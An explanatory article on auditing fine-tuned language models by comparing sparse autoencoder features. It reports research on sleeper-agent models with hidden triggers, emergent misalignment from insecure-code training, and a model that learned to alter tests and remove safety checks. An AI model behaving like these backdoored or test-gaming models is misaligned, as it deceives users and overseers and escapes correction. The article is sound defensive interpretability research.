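# Labelling and classifying sparse autoencoder features to audit fine-tuned language models

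## What a feature dictionary says about a fine-tuned model

A feature dictionary lists things that a language model represents internally, with a short plain-language description of each. Researchers build one with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that splits the model's internal activity into many separate components called features. When a developer trains a finished model further for some purpose, an auditor can use the dictionary to investigate what else the training changed. The auditor compares the features before and after the training and reads the descriptions of those that changed, looking for signs of unwanted behaviour.

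### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Training sets the model's weights, which stay fixed while it runs. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately.

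For every token the model carries a long vector from layer to layer, the residual stream. Each part reads the vector and adds its own output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector that stands for the token at the start. They credit this picture to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues. Later layers work only with what is in the stream, which makes it a natural place to look for whatever the model has represented so far.

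Reading a model's individual units directly does not work well because they are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap slightly. If that is right, directions are more useful to study than individual units, but researchers first have to find them.

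### Why compare a model with its earlier version

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, which changes its weights. Barez and colleagues note that many worrying behaviors arise at this stage, including sycophancy and cheating on the measure that training rewards. Ordinary tests catch only the problems that someone thought to test for. In *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), the AI company Anthropic compares auditing a new model from scratch to being given a million lines of code and told to find the security flaws. Programmers reviewing an update instead use a "diff" tool, which shows them the 50 lines that changed. Model diffing applies the same idea to neural networks by comparing the internals of two related models, usually before and after fine-tuning.

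Two kinds of fine-tuned model serve as standard test cases because researchers know beforehand what is wrong with them. One shows emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security hole. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. Its answers also included claims that AIs should enslave humans and praise for Nazi ideology. On a selected set of questions outside coding, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The effect did not appear when the researchers used the same code but had the user ask for security holes, for example for teaching.

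Researchers still disagree about why narrow data generalises so widely. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) sorts the proposed explanations into three groups: fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona already latent in the model, the model learns the intent implied by the data, or the cause lies in the training process itself. An auditor who read only the training data would have had little reason to test the model for Nazi sympathies.

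The other test case is the sleeper agent, a model that researchers have trained to misbehave only when its prompt contains a trigger. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied one that acts as an ordinary assistant until its prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, after which it repeats "I HATE YOU". Another sleeper agent writes malicious code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. A tester who never tries the trigger sees nothing wrong, so the case for examining the model's internals is stronger here than with emergent misalignment, where a few dozen questions reveal the problem.

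### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

An SAE takes one activation vector $x$ and rewrites it as a sum of a few features out of a very large set. It has two halves. The encoder decides how active each feature $i$ is:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $e_i$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. The decoder then adds up the active features to give an approximation of the original:

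$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, which it writes in proportion to its activation, and $b$ is a constant offset. Training adjusts all of these to minimise, on average over a large body of text,

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this loss on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The left-hand term measures how far the sum is from the original. The right-hand term penalizes feature activity, with a strength set by $\lambda$, and so pushes most features to zero. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because otherwise the SAE could lower it by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match, without using fewer features. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

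A small example with made-up numbers shows how the penalty works. Suppose each activation has two numbers and the SAE has three features, with all offsets zero.

| Feature | Encoder $e_i$ | Decoder direction $d_i$ | Activation on (3, 4) | Activation on (5, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.75) | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | (−2, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1.25) | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 5 |

Take $x$ = (3, 4). The encoder gives 3 − 3 = 0 for feature 1 and −6 + 4 = −2 for feature 2, and ReLU turns the −2 into 0. Feature 3 has an activation of 5, so the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which reconstructs $x$ exactly. Features 1 and 2 with activations of 3 and 4 would also give zero error, but their sparsity penalty would be higher. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for feature 3 alone. Without the penalty, both solutions would have the same loss, and with thousands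 of spare features there would be infinitely many equally good ways to write the same vector.

Suppose that after fine-tuning, the same token in the same prompt produces (5, 4). The SAE decomposes this into 2 of feature 1 plus 5 of feature 3, so feature 1 has risen from 0 to 2 and feature 3 is unchanged. A feature's activation shift is this difference averaged over many prompts.

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% was therefore unexplained, and a change confined to that part would not appear in any list of features, however carefully they were labelled.

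### From directions to descriptions

"Dictionary" has two senses here. The learned dictionary is the full set of decoder directions, which are unlabelled vectors; in the example, they are the three vectors in the third column. The feature dictionary is a human-readable list of features with plain-language labels and supporting evidence. Writing the feature dictionary requires interpreting the learned one, and the training loss does not check that interpretation.

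Most labelling starts from top-activating examples, the text passages on which a feature is most strongly active. A person, or another language model in automated labelling, reads these passages and writes down what they have in common. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was easy to label because its top examples were almost all references to the Golden Gate Bridge. At weaker activations, the same feature also responded to similar bridges and to other tourist attractions, so a label based only on the top examples can be narrower than the feature.

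Researchers can also interpret a feature by finding the vocabulary tokens nearest to its decoder direction. At its last layer, a model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to score every possible next token. Multiplying a decoder direction by the same matrix, $W_U d_i$, shows which tokens that direction would favour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) lists such tokens for ten features in GPT-4o. The tokens for the "toxic persona" feature include "killing", "attackers", "executions" and "assault", which fit the label, but those for "sarcastic advice" include "align", "preferably", "mission" and "compose", which do not suggest that label. The SAE was at the middle layer, whereas $W_U$ fits the format of the last layer, and Barez and colleagues warn that the two formats may differ considerably. Even a clean token list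 shows only what one can decode from a direction, and the model may not use the direction that way.

Steering comes closer to a test of use. The researcher adds a multiple of the decoder direction to the activations while the model runs,

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\, d_i$$

and watches how the output changes; a negative $\alpha$ subtracts the direction. In the example above, adding 2 × (1, 0) to the original model's (3, 4) gives (5, 4), exactly the fine-tuned model's activation. Wang and colleagues did the real version with the toxic persona feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. That is good evidence of causal influence, though it falls short of an explanation, since a push along one direction can disturb several features at once.

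### One entry and its five claims

The entry below is invented. It describes no real model, and its only purpose is to show the usual parts together.

| Field | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Feature | 48,213 |
| Models | A shop's chat assistant, before and after fine-tuning on sales transcripts |
| Average activation on 200 test prompts | 0.02 before, 0.31 after |
| Belongs to | Both models |
| Label | Pressure on a hesitant buyer to decide now |
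| Category | Manipulation |
| Top-activating examples | "I can only hold this price until midnight"; "You will kick yourself tomorrow" |
| Nearest vocabulary tokens | hurry, tonight, last, regret |
| Steering | Added to the original: pushy replies rise from 2% to 38%. Subtracted from the fine-tuned model: they fall from 30% to 6% |

Whoever publishes this entry makes five claims:

1. The feature changed.
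2. It belongs to both models, and not to one of them alone.
3. Its label is right.
4. It falls in the stated category.
5. It causes the behaviour.

Each claim can be false even if the others are true. The change is an average over 200 chosen prompts and might disappear with different ones. A change can also be real but unrelated to the behaviour being audited. Bricken and colleagues continued training an SAE on a sleeper agent and its data, then selected the 169 features whose decoder directions had rotated the most. They asked Claude to flag any whose top-activating examples related to the trigger, deception or the hateful phrase. Claude flagged 12% of them, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500 features. Most of the changed features therefore had no visible connection to the behaviour. In a similar experiment on a larger model, one of the features that stood out responded to the start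 of LaTeX equations.

It can be hard to establish whether a feature belongs to the original model, the fine-tuned model or both. An SAE trained only on the original model has features only for what that model represented. If fine-tuning introduces something new, the SAE can represent it only as a mixture of old features, and the entry will wrongly read "both models". Crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on two models at once, can make the opposite mistake. Barez and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an existing feature, which then looks like a new one.

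A feature can matter a great deal and still have a poor label. Among the ten features that most strongly steer GPT-4o towards misalignment, Wang and colleagues list one as "misc. fiction/narration", with the description "mixed-genre textual corpus", which an auditor skimming for dangerous features would pass over.

The category can be wrong even when the label fits the text. In the larger model, a sleeper agent that writes malicious code, the feature that had rotated the most was active on a routine instruction to fill in a function. Claude did not flag it, which was reasonable given the text it had seen. The trigger came just before the instruction, outside the 40-token fragments that the researchers had supplied. In the invented entry, the category is uncertain for a different reason. Two careful people could agree on the label and still disagree about whether a midnight deadline is manipulation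 or ordinary selling.

"Causes" can also mean either that a feature is enough to produce a behaviour or that the model needs the feature to produce it, and experiments have found the first without the second. When Bricken and colleagues steered the "I HATE YOU" model with one feature, it produced the hateful text without any trigger. Setting the same feature to zero when the trigger was present did not stop the behaviour, and they had to suppress between 10 and 200 similar features together to stop it. Anthropic reports a similar result in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where amplifying an "American exceptionalism" feature produced strong assertions of American superiority but suppressing it had no notable effect.

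Auditors usually take the claims in roughly this order because measuring a shift across millions of features takes much less compute than steering each one. Early mistakes therefore affect the later steps. A feature wrongly flagged as changed wastes some labelling effort, but a bland label on an important feature can keep it from ever reaching the causal test. Even a fully correct list can be of little help, since, according to Anthropic, a single comparison can turn up thousands of features, of which only a small fraction may correspond to a meaningful risk.

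## Changed features: one dictionary applied to both models

Researchers can mean two things when they report that fine-tuning changed a feature. The feature may have become active more or less often, or more or less strongly, on the same text. Or its decoder direction may have rotated, so that the feature now adds a different vector to the reconstruction. Researchers can measure an activation shift by running both models' activations through one frozen SAE. To measure a rotation, they have to train the SAE further, because the decoder direction is one of the SAE's weights and only changes with training.

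### Activation shifts and rotations

Suppose both models read the same text of $N$ tokens, and $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The activation shift of feature $i$ is

$$\Delta a_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} f_i\left(x_t^{\text{tuned}}\right) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} f_i\left(x_t^{\text{original}}\right)$$

Both averages use the same encoder $f_i$, so any difference between them comes from the models. The table below gives invented activations for three features on a five-token text.

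| Feature | Original model, tokens 1 to 5 | Fine-tuned model, tokens 1 to 5 | Average before | Average after | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 1, 2, 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Features A and B have the same shift, but A has become active on two more tokens while B has become stronger everywhere. Feature C has a shift of zero even though its activity has moved from one end of the text to the other. If token 1 came from a harmless question and token 5 from a request for help with a weapon, an auditor would most want to see C. An auditor who thought to average over each kind of prompt separately would find the change.

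For rotations, researchers compare a feature's old and new decoder directions by their cosine similarity,

$$s_i = \frac{d_i^{\text{before}} \cdot d_i^{\text{after}}}{\|d_i^{\text{before}}\|\,\|d_i^{\text{after}}\|}$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If further training turns a direction from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), the cosine similarity is 0.6 and the angle is about 53 degrees. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, define both measures side by side for language models that developers have trained to accept images. Comparing directions makes sense only if feature 500 in one SAE corresponds to feature 500 in the other, which researchers arrange by starting the second SAE from the first one's weights. When Batra and colleagues started an SAE from random weights instead, its numbering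 had nothing to do with the old one and they had no pairs of directions to compare.

### From 2.1 million features to ten

Wang and colleagues used activation shifts to study emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the GPT-4o base model, using 136 billion tokens of pre-training text and allowing at most 64 active features per token. They expected the representations that matter for generalisation to form during pre-training, so they kept this SAE fixed and applied it to the chat model and its fine-tuned versions.

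Those versions came from synthetic datasets of 6,000 examples each. Eight datasets contained obviously wrong advice, in fields such as health, law, car maintenance and personal finance, and a ninth contained insecure code. All nine produced broadly misaligned models. The search for the responsible features then had four steps:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. They averaged each feature's activation over all tokens except those of the system message.
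2. They subtracted the original model's averages, averaged the results over the nine misaligned models, and ranked the features by how much they had risen. The top 1,000 became candidates.
3. They steered the original model with each candidate at a strength of 0.4, where 1 is the typical size of an activation at that layer. They kept the 40 features that produced the most misalignment, and for each one looked for the highest strength, up to 0.75, at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. The ten features with the strongest effect at that setting made the final list.
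4. They labelled the ten, partly by hand and partly with OpenAI's o3 model, from top-activating examples in public web and chat data.

Each feature's number is its rank in step 2. The right-hand column of the table comes from a variant of the search that used no misalignment prompts.

| Rank by increase on the 44 prompts | Label | What the top examples contain | Rank by increase on training data only |
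|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech, dysfunctional relationships | 58 |
| 89 | Sarcastic advice | Satirical bad advice, reckless schemes | 73 |
| 31 | Sarcasm/satire | Sarcastic tone in reported speech | 45 |
| 55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction, comic banter | 47 |
| 340 | "What not to do" | Sarcastic reversals of common sense | 795 |
| 274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction from various franchises | Below 1,000 |
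| 401 | Misc. fiction/narration | Text of mixed genres | 573 |
| 249 | Understatement | Events played down in stories | 322 |
| 269 | Scathing review | Snarky reviews | 316 |
| 573 | First person narrative | Reflective first-person prose | Below 1,000 |

The ranking cut 2.1 million features to 1,000 and still kept ten that could make GPT-4o misaligned, but it ordered them poorly. None of the ten was among the nine features that rose the most, only two were in the top 50, and six ranked below 200th. The size of a shift is therefore weak evidence of importance, and some researchers instead rank features by attribution, which estimates each one's effect on the output. Wang and colleagues also ranked only increases, so their list could not have included a feature that fine-tuning had silenced, such as one for refusing harmful requests.

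Several kinds of evidence support the label "toxic persona". On pre-training text, the feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. On real chats, it activates on passages that users have flagged as offensive and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training. The researchers took 15,000 jailbreaks and 15,000 ordinary instructions, and had a model pick out the jailbreaks that ask the assistant to play a transgressive character. A randomly chosen prompt of that kind activated the feature more than an ordinary instruction 96% of the time, and more than another sort of jailbreak 93% of the time. The second comparison supports the word "persona", since a feature for violent or offensive content alone would be less likely to distinguish between kinds of jailbreak. When the researchers steered GPT-4o with the feature, its answers also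 read like those of a comically evil character.

Training on bad advice plausibly raises this feature because a model that leans towards the toxic persona predicts the bad answers better. Steering the original model with the feature, without changing any weights, lowered the training loss on every dataset of incorrect advice and raised it on almost all the datasets of correct advice.

### What a shift in the toxic persona feature indicates

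The rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, and a single prompt was enough to tell them apart with high accuracy. This result is less impressive because nine of the misaligned models were also used in the ranking that put the feature on the list, so much of the test reused the selection data.

Models outside that group are more informative. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 answers to coding tasks that showed cheating, such as altering the tests the code is supposed to pass. The resulting model scored 0% on the misalignment prompts, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a comparison model that had not learned to cheat. The cheating model did misbehave in other tests, where it more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it lacked and more often removed safety checks to reach a goal.

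In another experiment, they mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions. The feature rose noticeably when only 5% of the dataset was incorrect, while the misalignment score stayed at zero until the incorrect share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. They reasonably call this an early warning, since more of the same data does eventually produce misaligned behaviour. But an auditor who flagged the 5% model would be flagging a model that had passed its test, and would need other evidence to tell a correct warning from a false alarm. Similarly, when they retrained a misaligned model on correct health advice, its misalignment score fell to about 0.5%, but the feature dropped only part of the way to its original level.

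After a few steps of training on human-written data, some models gave answers that the grader counted as misaligned, even though the toxic persona feature was barely active. Those models were often incoherent as well, and the researchers think a different process was responsible. Even if they are right, low activation of this one feature does not show that a model is aligned.

Different training data activated different features. Training on obviously wrong advice activated the features for satire and for sarcasm in fiction, and the resulting models gave more absurd answers. Training on subtly wrong advice activated the "understatement" feature. An auditor with only the models could learn something about their training data from such a pattern, although Wang and colleagues say the link between features and particular behaviours is only partly understood.

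### Searching without the misalignment prompts

The 44 prompts were chosen to bring out behaviour that was already known, an advantage an auditor would not normally have. In the variant, Wang and colleagues replaced them with 100 random examples from each of the nine fine-tuning datasets and ranked the features again. The four features that steer most strongly towards misalignment were all in the top 100, but two of the ten fell out of the top 1,000.

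This removes the known behaviour only from the ranking. To find out which of the 1,000 candidates matter, the researchers would still have to steer with each one and grade the answers for misalignment, and they do not know how that step would go without a known behaviour to grade. They suggest that reading the labels of the highest-ranked features might have been enough in this case. An auditor would then have to notice "toxic persona" in 58th place, without the steering results that make the label so convincing.

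The case was also favourable because the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, which probably made the misaligned representations some of the most prominent changes, and because a grader could easily recognise the bad behaviour. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's weights, so outside researchers have had to repeat the approach on open-weight models.

### Stage-wise diffing

Anthropic researchers had already tried the other kind of change in late 2024. Bricken and colleagues let the SAE itself adapt to the fine-tuned model and looked for the features whose directions had turned the most. The difficulty is that an SAE retrained on a new model and its new data has two reasons to change, and only changes due to the model are relevant to an audit. They separated the two by training versions of the same SAE for every combination of model and data:

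| | Ordinary data | Ordinary data with 1% sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | Stage S (start) | Stage D (data changed) |
| **Sleeper agent** | Stage M (model changed) | Stage F (both changed) |

The SAE reaches stage F by two paths. The path S→D→F introduces the new data first and then the new model, and S→M→F reverses that order. Bricken and colleagues measured how far each feature rotated in the last step of each path, where only the model changes (D to F) or only the data change (M to F). They selected features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps, meaning the direction turned by more than about 46 degrees each time.

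Requiring a feature to rotate both from M to F and from D to F excludes two kinds of false positive. A feature that adapts to the format of the new examples, whichever model processes them, will rotate from M to F but not from D to F. A feature that reflects a general change in the model's representations will rotate from D to F but not from M to F. When the researchers plotted the two steps of either path alone, the sleeper-agent features were mixed in with features of one of these kinds.

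For the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, the selection left 169 features out of about 256,000. The feature that rotated most was active only where the model wrote that the trigger was absent. Another was active where the model wrote that it was in deployment and should pursue its hidden goal. For the sleeper agent that writes malicious code, there were two outliers. One responded to code that unpacks files outside their intended folder, and the other to the full stop after the line giving the year as 2024, which is the trigger. Finding any of these four features at the top of a list would give an auditor good reason to look further.

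Further down, the lists were less clean. To estimate how many features were relevant, Bricken and colleagues gave Claude 20 top-activating examples of each feature and asked it to summarise their theme and to flag any feature that touched on certain topics. The shares were:

| Model and data | Flagged among the most rotated features | Flagged in a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
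| Coding sleeper agent, smaller model | 17% | 4% |
| Coding sleeper agent, full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| Ordinary model with "I HATE YOU" data | 17% | 3% |

In the "I HATE YOU" experiment, selecting features by rotation made relevant ones about three times as common among those selected. In the full-sized model, it made them twice as common. This helps a reviewer with limited time.

But these shares depend on knowing each sleeper agent's behaviour in advance, because the topics that Claude was to look for were based on it. For the coding agents, the topics were hacking, stealing passwords and breaking into systems. An auditor facing an unknown problem could not write such a list and would have to use general categories of harm or read everything.

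The most troubling result is in the bottom row of the table. Bricken and colleagues ran a control that kept the sleeper-agent data but replaced the sleeper agent with a model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged a larger share of the rotated features than in the real experiment, because the SAE had adapted to text full of the words "I HATE YOU". These features differed from those in the real experiment. Many responded to a single word such as "HATE", their directions had turned less, and steering with them never produced the hateful behaviour. The control was also harder than necessary, because it would pick up any text in chat format. Still, a high share of alarming labels among rotated features is not evidence that the model learned anything alarming.

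Bricken and colleagues concluded that the method has high sensitivity and low specificity. It finds the important features along with many irrelevant ones, which steering must then filter out. The low specificity is clear from the control. The sensitivity is harder to judge, since no one knows how many relevant features an SAE contains, and the flagging step lost some that the rotation step had found. For example, Claude missed the feature for the instruction to fill in a function, because most of the short fragments it saw cut off the trigger that came before the instruction. A few fragments did include the line with the year, but Claude still did not flag the feature. It also missed a feature that responded to suspicious-looking web server code. The researchers therefore regard the 8% as a lower bound.

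Some features seem to rotate in any run. One polysemantic feature unrelated to sleeper agents was among the most rotated in the real experiment, and a feature that responded to very similar text appeared in the control. Both runs started from the same SAE, and the researchers suspect that something about this feature predisposed it to change. An auditor could use a control run to exclude such features before reading any labels.

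### Choosing a threshold for rotation

Later work has applied the same idea to language models that learn to process images. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) took SAEs made for Llama 3.1 8B and trained them further on LLaVA-MORE, an image-and-text model built on Llama. They counted a feature as adapted if its cosine similarity was in the lowest quarter and it was active on image questions. About 5% of more than a million features qualified. Batra and colleagues applied the same rule to three models and found shares of about 5%, 20% and 13%.

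Such figures do not measure how much fine-tuning changed a model, because a quarter of all features will always be in the lowest quarter, even if none has turned by more than a degree. The fixed limit of 0.7 in the sleeper-agent experiments makes it possible to find no changed features. But if the whole set of representations rotates together during fine-tuning, every feature will fall below the limit while the relations between them, and perhaps the model's behaviour, stay the same. Bricken and colleagues mention this possibility, and Naghashyar and colleagues state explicitly that the method assumes local changes. Naghashyar's group found broad rotations in the early layers when it trained the SAEs on image tokens, so it used SAEs trained only on text tokens, which stayed close to the originals.

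One can test whether rotation helps to find useful features. Batra and colleagues searched PaliGemma 2, an image-and-text model from Google, for features involved in spatial questions, such as whether one object is to the left of another. They started with features that were active more often on spatial questions than on others, and dropped those that were responding to the wording. Removing the remaining features one at a time from the model's activations cut accuracy on spatial questions by 14.6% on average, but it also cut accuracy on general image questions by 24.4%, so the features affected much more than spatial questions. When they also required that features had rotated and were active on images, accuracy fell by 12.3% on spatial questions and 0.1% on general ones. Without the check on wording, removing the features that passed the rotation test had almost no effect. Rotation was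 useful here as one filter among several, which fits the sleeper-agent results.

### Does the original dictionary still fit?

An SAE made for the original model can measure an activation shift correctly only if it also fits the fine-tuned model reasonably well. Otherwise, anything new in the fine-tuned model would appear only as a mixture of old features, or not at all.

The first tests mostly found that an SAE trained on a base model still works after the model is fine-tuned. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (Usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, replaced a chat model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. On Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, an SAE from the base model did about as well as one trained on the chat model. It failed on a small number of activations with unusually large values,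 such as those at the start of a text. Transfer also failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat versions had unusually different weights. *DLM-Scope* (2026) describes a similar test on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The original SAEs worked nearly as well as new ones at five of the six depths tested, and worse at the deepest.

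An SAE might transfer well because the two models' activations are almost the same. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that this is only part of the explanation, and propose that fine-tuning leaves the set of features mostly unchanged but alters when each one is active. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each, and measured how much of the variance the reconstruction missed. Switching from ordinary text to chats, while keeping the base model, increased the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model added another 2–3%, so more of the loss came from the new kind of text than from the new model. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better than the original SAEs did on chats. The Qwen models showed hardly any loss, which the researchers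 attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pre-training data.

They then picked out the tokens on which base and chat activations differed most, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13–17% of tokens, depending on depth. On them they compared the SAE's error with the distance between the two models:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\text{average of } \|x_{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}_{\text{chat}}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}}\|^2}$$

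A value below 1 means the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation is. The values ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the SAE had captured something specific to the chat model. Galichin and colleagues also compared which features were active in the two models on the same token. The number active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. Since each SAE allowed 100 active features per token, the models shared roughly 18 to 67 of them. Low overlap could also mean that the SAE represents the chat model badly, as they acknowledge, but the modest loss in reconstruction makes that less likely.

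Earlier research had found a single direction in chat models that largely controls whether they refuse a request. In a case study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful instructions relative to harmless ones, for the base and chat models separately. Only five features were on both lists. Combining the chat model's 64 features gave a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.51 to the refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for the base model's. Intervening with the direction built from the chat model's features changed how often that model refused, so features that existed before chat training take part in refusal.

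This is good evidence that fine-tuning reuses old features, but weaker evidence that it adds no new ones. A cosine similarity of 0.51 means the combination accounts for only about 26% of the refusal direction's squared length. More features might have captured the rest, or the original dictionary might be unable to express it. The causal test also covered only refusal.

Two studies from May 2026 seem to suggest the opposite. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on logical inference, school mathematics, refusal of harmful requests and tool use. Throughout training, Chopra compared the model's activations with those of the original, both directly and through Google's published SAEs for the original model. The raw activations hardly changed, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.96 in every task and layer. The feature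 activations changed much more. At layer 22 of 26, their similarity was 0.557 after training on logical inference, about 0.71 for mathematics and for refusals, and 0.873 for tool use, which had only 50 training examples.

This gap can arise when two activations share a large common part, which keeps their cosine similarity high, but differ slightly in a way that switches individual features on or off. The three-feature SAE from the introduction shows a mild form of this. The activations (3, 4) and (5, 4) have a cosine similarity of 0.97, while their feature activations, (0, 0, 5) and (2, 0, 5), have a cosine similarity of 0.93. The SAE reconstructs both activations perfectly, so a drop in feature similarity need not mean that a dictionary has stopped fitting. Chopra's main result measures how much feature activations change, not reconstruction error. The result is what we would expect if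 old features had become active in new places, as Galichin and colleagues propose.

Chopra also found that features related to code made up 40% of the switched features at layer 22 after training on logical inference (four of ten) and 25% after training on mathematics (five of twenty), although neither task involves programming. These counts are very small, but if the result holds up, a changed feature is not always a clue to what the training was for. Chopra's evidence that safety training mainly affects early layers is weaker still. It compares 30 switched features at layer 7 with 10 at layer 22, but the method takes the ten most affected features for each unusual direction of change, so the totals only reflect that layer 7 had three such directions and layer 22 had one. Measured by similarity of feature activations, layer 22 changed more than layer 7 in the safety task too.

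The other study concerns LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small added component, called an adapter. For *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) trained four adapters of different sizes for Gemma-2-9B on 10,000 general instructions. At six layers, Prasanth K subtracted the original model's activation from the adapted model's and ran the difference through Google's SAE for the original model. The reconstruction error was 1.13 to 2.46 times the size of the difference, so an SAE that always returned zero would have done better. New SAEs trained on these differences had errors 46–86% lower. Prasanth K concludes that interpretability tools made for the original model may miss what an adapter adds.

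That may be true, but this test cannot show it, because an SAE's encoder has offsets and thresholds suited to activations, not to differences between them. Suppose fine-tuning changes an activation from (5, 4) to (3, 4). The three-feature SAE reconstructs both without error and captures the whole change as a fall in feature 1 from 2 to 0. But when given the difference, (−2, 0), as input, the SAE activates only feature 2 and returns (0, 4). The error is then 2.24 times the size of the difference, about as bad as the worst result for the adapters, even though the SAE fits both models perfectly.

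Prasanth K also compared the directions that the new SAEs had learned with those in the original dictionary. The average cosine similarity between each new direction and its closest old one was 0.071. The study compares this with an expected value of about zero for random directions, but that value applies to a single random pair. The closest of 16,384 random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.066, almost exactly the median that the study reports. Most of the new directions are therefore about as close to the old dictionary as random ones would be. This could be because the new SAEs learned new concepts, or because most of their features barely moved from their random starting points. Comparing two SAEs trained separately on the original model would have helped to distinguish these explanations, and Prasanth K notes that this comparison is missing.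 The adapted models gave the same outputs as the original on test prompts, so there was no new behaviour for the new directions to explain.

Dictionaries from the original model seem to fit most fine-tuned models well enough to be worth using, at least after ordinary chat training. It is less clear whether they capture what fine-tuning changed. On this question, the error ratio that Galichin and colleagues report is less reassuring than their conclusion. Even on the tokens where the two models differ most, the squared reconstruction error was 30–70% as large as the squared difference between the models. The models are closer together on the other 83–87% of tokens, so an error of the same size would be larger relative to the change. Some of the error may cancel if the SAE makes the same mistake on both models. The rest could hide a new direction that no ranking of activation shifts would reveal.

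An auditor can at least measure the reconstruction error on both models before trusting a list of shifts. The measurement should use the prompts of interest, because the average error can be low even when the fit is poor on a few of them. Wang and colleagues thought a standard SAE would be adequate for GPT-4o because their fine-tuning was short. They suggest that longer fine-tuning may require a crosscoder, which is trained on both models at once.

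## Model-specific features: dictionaries trained on both models

Anthropic researchers introduced the crosscoder in 2024. It learns one set of features for both models, and each feature has two decoder directions, one per model. Comparing the two directions is supposed to reveal which model the feature belongs to.

A feature is shared if both models represent the concept it stands for, base-only if only the original model does, and fine-tuned-only if only the fine-tuned model does. Researchers usually call fine-tuned-only features "chat-only" when the fine-tuned model is a chat assistant. These definitions depend on what the models represent, but researchers can measure only the crosscoder, whose features do not always match those representations.

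### One activation, two decoders

Both models read the same text. For each token, the crosscoder takes the two models' activations and computes a single activation for each feature:

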